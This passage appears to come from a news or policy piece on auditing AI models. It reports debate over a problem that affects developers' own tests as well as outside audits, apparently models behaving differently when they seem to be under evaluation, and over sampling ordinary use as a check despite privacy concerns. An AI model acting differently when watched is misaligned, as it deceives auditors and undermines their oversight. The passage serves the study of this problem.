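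This problem affects developers' own tests at least as much as outside audits, so it is not a reason to leave testing to developers. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not appear to be under evaluation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that samples of ordinary use cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors would probably need both tests and samples of ordinary use, but access to real users' conversations would raise privacy problems that the accord does not address.
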